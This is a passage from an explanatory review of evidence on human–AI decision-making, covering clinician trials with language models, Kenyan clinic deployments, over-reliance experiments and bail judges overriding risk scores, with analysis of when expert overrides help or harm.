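Results for newer systems are much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results, and they checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a measure of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the plausible ranges overlap.

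### Who was better to begin with

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone.

In more than 95% of the arrangements that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They illustrate this pattern with an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues used the same design for several tasks.

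| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could overrule the AI got four fewer answers right per 100 hotel reviews than the AI alone, but 17 more per 100 birds. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can also tell when the AI is wrong, but did not test this.

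If that is right, then as the AI gets more accurate, more tasks move from the bird row to the hotel row, where an overseer's veto makes decisions worse.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations fell short by 0.27 when people chose among set options, as a doctor does when deciding whether to extubate. They were 0.19 ahead when people wrote or designed something, though chance could explain that gain. The results behind these averages varied widely (*I*-squared was 98%), so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital's system.

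Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers run the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover when to distrust the AI. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

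Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, but that estimate is based on 24 results and is compatible with a small loss. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

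Doctors in intensive care get this kind of feedback when they extubate a patient too early, but almost never when they wait too long. They could therefore learn when to distrust an AI's recommendation to extubate, but would learn much less about when to distrust a recommendation to wait.

### Doctors with language models on written cases

Most trials of doctors with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use written descriptions of patients, called vignettes. The best-known early result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the possible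 diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

The doctors' median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The plausible effect of using GPT-4 ranged from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the doctors who used it.

The 92% should be treated with caution because it comes from three runs through the same six cases, with instructions that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors wrote their own instructions, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used such a chatbot at most once before. Clinicians had also picked out and summarised the facts of each case in advance, which is a large part of a doctor's work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions,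 or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

Later trials suggest that the way doctors work with the model matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers customised a GPT model to collaborate with clinicians by setting out its assessment alongside theirs, with criticisms. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion after theirs, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not clearly better than the clinicians who worked with it. These clinicians gained much more from the AI than Goh's doctors had, but there was still no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

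Doctors also did better with AI advice when deciding what to do next rather than making a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on five patient-management cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than the others and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

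In a more recent trial, doctors using certified medical software were faster but no more accurate than doctors using an ordinary search. The trial, ALLIANCE (Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three difficult cases taken from published reports. Only about a quarter of the doctors specialised in rheumatology, the field the cases came from. Those with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

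Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the doctors' accuracy before and after they looked anything up. It rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the group using AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the group using conventional tools. Without the second group, the 11-point improvement would have seemed to be due to the AI, when doctors could get the same improvement from a search engine.

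| Trial, all on written cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| ALLIANCE | 35% | 33% | 33% |

Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the trials. The trials measured different things, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

In two other studies, people working with AI did better than either alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues gave medical students rheumatology cases, and students who used a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists and AI looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 vignettes. Pharmacists working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but their accuracy was still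 only 61%. Combining the two may work well for finding errors because a pharmacist and an AI can each catch some that the other misses.

Time may be part of the explanation. Roemer's students and the doctors in the management trial improved with AI, and both groups took longer when they used it. The students spent 505 seconds on each case with the model and 287 without it. The ALLIANCE doctors took less than half as long with AI and did not improve, while Goh's doctors took about as long with it as without it and gained little. People may benefit from advice mainly when they take the time to compare it with their own reasoning, though four trials with different tasks and participants can only suggest this.

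*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice, though it did not involve real patients. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with AI and 65% without it.

### Language models in real clinics

The largest studies of actual care come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years, see most of its patients. Penda's AI Consult tool checks the officer's notes as the officer writes them and gives an alert if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards.

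Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's.

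The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement and made a small gain hard to detect. Independent reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the AI. But they judged what the officers wrote, and an AI that comments on notes may improve the notes more than it improves the care.

Officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these must have been among the 805 cases where officers departed from the advice, since they followed it fully in only 195.

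The same clinics also provide evidence of the opposite mistake, accepting bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful AI recommendations in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. Yet in 62% of all the records, officers changed nothing after seeing the AI's output. The review looked back at existing records, so it can't show how many of the 67 the officers would have written anyway. But it suggests that their general reluctance to act on the AI's advice did little to protect patients from harmful advice.

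Doctors can also stop consulting an AI. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, an AI used in one unit of a busy emergency department but not in a parallel unit. The study covered 1,138 patients across the two units. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

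Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the hourly decline to fatigue, although doctors near the end of a shift may also have fewer new patients to ask about. Like a weaning protocol that only prompts, SHAKED could not help a patient whose doctor was too busy to look at it.

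None of these results shows how patients would have fared under AI alone. The evidence that AI can beat the doctors who use it comes from written cases and, at best, from patients' charts. M3 Global Research reports that OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed doctors at diagnosis on tests that included the charts of 76 emergency patients, but someone had already examined those patients and written the charts. In a small step towards testing AI in actual care, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched every conversation, but there was no comparison group. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

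Agreement with an AI is easier to measure in real care than accuracy, but it can be misleading. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The clinicians had seen the list, so the agreement could mean that the AI was good or that clinicians tended to defer to it.

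### Counting the same evidence twice

Even accurate advice can make an expert's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which seeing an AI's predictions lowered the quality of radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew.

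Other studies of scans are more favourable to AI assistance on average. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians caught 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. They correctly cleared 82% of patients without cancer when working without AI, and 87% when working with it. The overall improvement was not statistically significant. Agarwal's result therefore doesn't mean that AI usually harms radiologists' work, but it needs an explanation.

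Amin and colleagues offer one by splitting the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds − cost of combining it badly

The effect of AI advice on an expert's decisions has two parts. The first is how much better a perfect reasoner would decide with both the AI's information and the expert's than with the expert's alone. This can't be negative, since a perfect reasoner could ignore useless advice. The second is how far the real expert falls short of the perfect reasoner. Advice does harm when the second part is larger than the first.

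They study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when both rest on the same facts. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has an even chance of managing without the tube. A good ratio of breathing rate to breath volume then quadruples the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI using the same ratio correctly reports 80%. A doctor who has already counted the ratio but treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence quadruples the odds again, to 16 to 1, and now believes the chance is 94%.

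That error can change the decision. If, as before, extubating too early does nine times as much harm as a needless day of waiting, extubation is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. Without the AI, the doctor would rightly keep these patients on the ventilator. With it, the doctor extubates them all, which does 180 units of harm per 100 patients instead of 80, even though the AI made no mistake.

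If the AI had instead based its 80% on overnight carbon dioxide readings that the doctor had not seen, and these were independent of the breathing ratio, the true chance would be 94%. Extubating 100 such patients would cause about 53 units of harm and waiting would cause 94, so the doctor would be right to extubate. The doctor does the same calculation in both cases, but it is correct only when the AI's estimate is based on information the doctor doesn't have.

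Amin and colleagues call the share of the AI's information that the expert already has the overlap, and work out what happens as the AI improves:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Expert with AI does best | Expert with AI does best | AI alone does best |
| Medium | Expert alone does best | Expert with AI does best | AI alone does best |
| High | Expert alone does best | Expert alone, then AI alone | AI alone does best |

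When overlap is high, the expert should not see the advice at any stage. In every row, the AI alone eventually performs best if people get no better at using it.

This is a mathematical model, and it covers only one way of misusing advice. The Kenyan officers who disregarded sound alerts made a different mistake. The model also treats overlap as roughly fixed while the AI improves, because the expert and the AI draw on a fixed pool of sources. A hospital could change that by connecting the AI to measurements doctors rarely look at, or by telling doctors which facts the AI has already used.

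### Following an AI that is wrong

Over-reliance (accepting a wrong recommendation) can persist even when patients' results contradict the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors. The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invended disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

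The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each type of patient.

| | Gave the drug, "high" v "low" | Rated effectiveness, "high" v "low" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
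| Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | 89% v 56% | 70 v 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2 (118 doctors) | 78% v 37% | 68 v 47 | 0 for both |

The doctors' choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. About 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would then recover, so the labels would look right to anyone who only counted recoveries. To see the mistake, a doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were the same in both groups. In the second experiment, a doctor also had to notice how well untreated patients did, but the average doctor left only six or seven of the "high" patients untreated.

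The AI may not have been responsible. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public, even though it did not present the labels as coming from an AI. The doctors' attitudes to AI also made no clear difference. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* supports the same conclusion.

That 2026 article describes a randomised study in which doctors adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist. People may trust any advice that carries an authoritative label.

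Deferring to the label was also more reasonable in the experiments than it would be on a ward. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no other facts about the patients, and could well have assumed that someone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept this, but point out that the doctors also misjudged the drug after seeing 60 results. A doctor with real patients would have more to go on, but would rarely see 60 similar cases in a row and learn each result immediately.

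Wrong AI advice can lower experts' accuracy more than correct advice raises it. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a small study, family doctors saw pictures of skin problems and then an invented AI's opinion. When the AI was right about everyday cases, correct diagnoses rose by 13 percentage points. When it was wrong, they fell by 24 points, and the doctors became slightly more confident. On these figures, the advice would improve diagnosis overall if the AI were wrong in fewer than about 35% of cases, but this estimate is rough because the cases it got wrong were of a different kind.

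Doctors' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in ALLIANCE too. Doctors with the software were right 33% of the time, but their average confidence was 57%. MedPage Today reports that over-reliance on the software appeared substantial and under-reliance uncommon.

Experts catch some kinds of AI error well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of an AI's responses. They usually spotted it, and their assessments with the AI contained fewer errors overall. Some of these mistakes were easy to check, such as a finding that was not in the heart scan report. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors could not have detected the mistake from any single patient. A doctor who reviews one recommendation at a time is better placed to catch mistakes that can be checked against a patient's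 records than mistakes that only show up across many patients.

### Does using AI wear down the skill to oversee it?

Recht worried that professionals who defer to rules all day would lose their skill. The medical reference service epocrates warns that regular use of AI may also erode the abilities that supervision depends on. Short experiments like Goh's, in which doctors used GPT-4 for an hour, can't test this. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skills over time.

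A moderate loss of skill could matter a great deal. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong about 30 of 100 patients, the overseer corrected 18 of its errors and overturned seven correct decisions. If years of relying on the AI cut the share of errors caught from 60% to 20%, and the AI's accuracy stayed the same, the overseer would correct only six errors and still overturn seven correct decisions. Patients would then be better off if the overseer could not overrule the AI, assuming both kinds of mistake did equal harm.

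To measure the loss of diagnostic skill, researchers would have to give some doctors an AI for months or years, withhold it from others, and then test both groups without it. They would also need to test how well each group spots the AI's errors, because a doctor might become worse at unaided diagnosis while learning where the AI tends to fail.

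## When experts overrule an AI, do they pick the right cases?

An expert can be good at spotting an AI's mistakes and still make decisions worse by overruling it. Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The expert overrides it in 100 cases, correcting 30 errors and reversing 70 right answers. That leaves 900 + 30 − 70 = 860 correct decisions, 40 fewer than the AI alone would have made. The expert still corrected three times as many errors as chance would predict, since 100 random overrides would have corrected only about ten.

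When there are two options and either mistake is equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them correct an error. An expert therefore has to pick out the AI's errors more than five times as often as random selection would if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and more than 25 times as often if it is wrong in 2%. With a 2% error rate, 1,000 cases contain only 20 errors, so 100 overrides would do more harm than good even if they corrected all 20, because the other 80 would replace correct answers with wrong ones.

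Often the two mistakes are not equally harmful. If missing an error does *c* times as much harm as a needless override, the share of overrides that must be right falls to

1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If extubating too early does nine times as much harm as a needless day of waiting, a doctor who blocks an AI's recommendations to extubate has to be right only one time in ten to break even. A doctor who extubates when the AI advises waiting risks the greater harm to avoid the lesser one, so *c* is one-ninth and the doctor has to be right nine times in ten.

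Even with the lower bar, a doctor may still need to do better than chance at picking which recommendations to block. If 10% of the AI's recommendations to extubate were wrong, blocking them at random would do as much good as harm. But an AI designed to weigh the harms the same way would recommend extubation only when the chance of success was above 90%. If its estimates were sound, fewer than 10% of those recommendations would be wrong, so blocking them at random would do more harm than good.

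### The outcome nobody sees

Good and bad overrides are hard to count because much of the information is usually missing. Suppose an AI recommends extubation for 100 patients. Doctors agree in 80 cases, and 72 of those patients manage without the tube. The other 20 stay on the ventilator, so nobody learns how they would have done without it. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 overrides could have been right. If the 20 would have done as well as the 80, two overrides were right and 18 were wrong. But this assumes that the doctors had no useful reason for picking those patients, and the hospital is trying to find out whether they did.

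Seeing the 20 patients come off the ventilator later also doesn't show whether the doctors were right to be cautious. For this reason, the records of Namen's neurosurgical patients and Coplin's delayed patients could not show whether the doctors' caution was justified.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of a judge who refuses bail, so nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. When an expert instead overrides the AI to release a defendant or remove a breathing tube, a mistake leaves evidence, such as a new arrest or a reintubation. A hospital that judged overrides only by their visible failures would therefore notice the rash ones but miss the overcautious ones.

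### Bail judges and a risk score

The most thorough field study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. By law, the judges could consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

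Angelova and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing judges with one another. Which judge heard a case depended largely on the shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. If a judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would have shown the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge did this, but release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. The researchers drew a line through the judges' results, extended it to a 100% release rate, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have offended or missed court if released.

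They then repeated the exercise for defendants below each risk score. The algorithm recommended releasing a little over 80% of defendants. If all of them had been released, an estimated 13.8% would have committed misconduct. A judge who released the same share of defendants, 17% of whom committed misconduct, would have chosen worse than the algorithm. Leniency alone couldn't explain the difference, because the release rates match.

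On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with the 14.7% expected if everybody had been released. Taken literally, this means the defendants they detained were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released, although the 14.7% is uncertain by a point or two.

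The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, though that share is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise). The results also changed little when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

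These judges received a written report with some information that the algorithm did not use: details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warning signs an official had noted. But they learned little beyond the report. They usually decided before the hearing, a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A doctor who has examined a patient has far more information. The method also compares whole sets of decisions, so it shows which judges chose badly but not which overrides were mistakes.

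Earlier work suggests that judges also choose poorly without advice. *Man and machine* describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm in simulations reduced either crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences.

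By contrast, judges were probably often right to overrule the PSA, the bail score whose recommendations had higher error rates than judges' own decisions, because it seems to have recommended cash bail too readily. In a randomised trial that *Man and machine* describes, judges who saw the score followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it.

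### When the expert wants something else

An override can look like a mistake because the expert has a different goal. Virginia's courts use a risk score to recommend which non-violent offenders should avoid prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score produced no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An earlier version (2019) reported that fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to prison received one.

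In many of the departures, judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because young people reoffend more. If judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only four. Much of this leniency was an error if reoffending is all that matters. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, and the score did not take blame into account.

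*Man and machine* calls this the omitted payoff problem, and it applies to hospitals too. A doctor might keep a dying patient on the ventilator until his daughter arrives, and an audit of days on the ventilator would count that as a bad override. The calculation at the start of this section needs an agreed definition of an error, and the AI's designers may have chosen one that the expert doesn't share.

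Other goals are harder to defend. Albright studied a Kentucky reform that used risk scores to set a default bail decision, and found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher terms when the defendant was Black.

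Experts may also be protecting themselves. Many of the Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance brought little benefit.

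### Managers, doctors, screeners and advisers

Evidence from hiring also favours the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes an experiment in which job applicants picked by a machine but not by human screeners were 14% more likely to pass an interview and receive an offer than applicants picked by both. The interviews were double-blind, so the interviewers' opinion of the machine can't explain the result.

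The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues on guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than random choice. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. This may reflect superior knowledge, but low adherence alone does not show that they were healthier for it.

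Child-protection workers provide some of the best evidence that experts can choose the right cases. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of hotline staff who screened calls with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score shown misestimated the child's risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. In another study that Lee and colleagues describe, the gap in how often Black and white children's cases went forward was 20% under the algorithm alone, but screeners' judgement reduced it to 9%. The first result shows that the workers could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, but neither result shows that more than half of the overrides were right.

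University advisers also seem to know things an algorithm doesn't. At Georgia State University, an early-warning system flagged students at risk, and five specially trained advisers decided what to do for each one. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who could not walk far because of a medical condition. The adviser found classes in nearby rooms, a step that nothing in the university's administrative data would have prompted, and the student did well that term.

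To test whether such cases were common, Schechtman and colleagues paired students whose records were nearly identical. If advisers' actions reflected no information beyond those records, swapping the actions within each pair would not weaken the link between actions and results. Swapping did weaken it for five of the 20 types of action, which made up about two-thirds of the actions advisers took (5,615 of 8,385).

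This does not mean that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were expert, because an action must pass the test to count as expertly chosen but can also pass for other reasons. Students who plan to return next term are more likely to ask for help with their timetable, so timetable advice would be associated with returning even if it had no effect. Three of the five types of action were associated with worse grades. The advisers' notes suggest that they had picked out students in trouble, which would explain this, but the figures alone can't rule out bad advice. The system only flagged students and the advisers chose the response, so they were not overruling a recommendation. The study therefore supports the idea that experts have useful extra information, which good overrides require, but it did not test any overrides.

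### Overrides in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can set the right answer in advance, so they avoid the problem of unseen outcomes. According to Lee and colleagues, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were *less* likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If overseers in a hospital behaved the same way, they would do better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

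Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to distinguish true stories from lies with help from a fictitious AI. The AI was right 89% of the time for half of them and 54% of the time for the rest. The researchers measured how well people and the AI separated truths from lies on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

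| | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Weak AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People made the accurate AI's judgements much worse, and their small improvement to the weak AI's judgements could be due to chance. The weak AI made many errors, but most people are no better than guessing at detecting lies, so they could not tell which of its judgements were wrong. Overriding an AI that often makes errors is useful only if the overseer has some skill at the task.

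Participants also changed the accurate AI's verdicts more when it called a story a lie. They moved those verdicts an average of 17 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "true" verdicts only three points towards "lie". They changed the "lie" verdicts most when the AI was very confident. The scale explains part of this, because an extreme verdict can move in only one direction, but participants did not make larger changes to the AI's more confident "true" verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing anyone of lying.

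The confidence levels in this experiment were random, so ignoring them did not make the participants less accurate. With a real AI whose confidence tracked its accuracy, they would have rejected some of the advice most likely to be right. People who thought they were better than the AI also departed further from its advice. The participants were members of the public with no special training, though Loconte and colleagues note that police officers are not much better at detecting lies.

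### Ways to observe the rejected option

Outside the laboratory, researchers can estimate the missing outcomes in several ways, each with limits. Without these methods, records can be almost useless. Angelova and colleagues analysed their data assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have offended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

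Their solution, comparing decision-makers who receive similar cases, narrowed this to about 90%. This method requires many experts, near-random allocation of cases and a clear, measurable goal. Few intensive care units could meet these conditions. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the results were generally too imprecise to show whether a particular judge was better than the algorithm. A doctor would need a great many overrides to find out whether hers helped patients.

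Random assignment gives clearer answers. When a doctor and an AI disagree, a hospital could choose at random which recommendation to follow, but this would be ethical only if the doctor considered both options acceptable, as in Manno's small trial of early extubation. That would exclude the overrides doctors feel surest about, including the ones most likely to save a life. Such experiments are much easier in hiring, because interviewing an applicant whom a screener would have rejected puts nobody in danger.

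Lee and colleagues found an ethical way to vary the advice instead. They built two models that predicted college admissions about equally well but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. A higher score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers were evidently not swayed by arbitrary differences between models, but they might also have ignored a score that was worth following. The experiment can't show whether they did, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

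Trials of algorithmic advice also have to allow for people changing as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 did so. If a trial shows a doctor the AI's advice for a random half of her patients, what she learns from it may change how she treats the other half. Comparing the two halves would then not measure the AI's full effect. She may also come to trust the AI too much or grow tired of its alerts, and a short trial could miss both.

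Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people use the AI throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing long-term users with people who have just started would show how habits change, and comparing people who have just stopped with those who never used it would measure any loss of skill.

A cheaper approach is to run the AI silently, recording its recommendations without showing them to staff. This shows how often doctors' decisions differ from the AI's recommendations before anyone relies on it. If the AI would have advised waiting for many patients whom doctors safely extubated, it is too cautious. But when the AI recommends extubation and doctors wait, silent running can't show what would have happened if they had extubated the patient. It also can't show which recommendations doctors would override if they saw them.

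Expert reviewers can also judge overrides from the records, as they did in the Kenyan clinics, but they see only what somebody wrote down. If a doctor kept a tube in because the patient had a weak cough, and didn't record the cough, she would look as if she had ignored good advice for no reason.

### What marks out a useful override

The clearest clues come from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's comparison of bail judges who were likely to beat the algorithm with those who were not. The two groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

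The groups differed in how well they used facts the algorithm did not have. For each group, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The better judges outperformed their group's model, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, so whatever else the weaker judges were considering made their decisions less accurate.

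Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which was strongly related to risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted a warning sign, such as a threat to others, even though such signs predicted misconduct. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges also ordered treatment or supervision more often, so some of their advantage may have come from what happened after release.

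Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not clearly change after such cases. An intensive care doctor whose last extubation went badly might similarly delay extubating the next few patients, though nothing about those patients has changed.

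These comparisons involve only 62 judges, and the researchers grouped them using noisy estimates, so any single difference could be misleading. Still, the comparisons fit the other field evidence. The adviser knew about a medical condition, and the hotline staff often noticed that a score was wrong. In each case, the expert had specific information about the person that affected the likely outcome and that the algorithm lacked or had got wrong. A general feeling that a patient is not ready, or a memory of a recent disaster, is not that kind of information.

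A specific reason is also easier to check than a doctor's overall record, because a hospital could collect enough cases to test the reason long before it had enough to judge any one doctor. If several doctors override an AI because of a weak cough, the hospital can pool those cases and check whether weak coughs predict failed extubation among similar patients who were extubated. This won't show exactly what would have happened to the patients who were kept intubated.

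## What do law and liability ask of the expert who oversees an AI?

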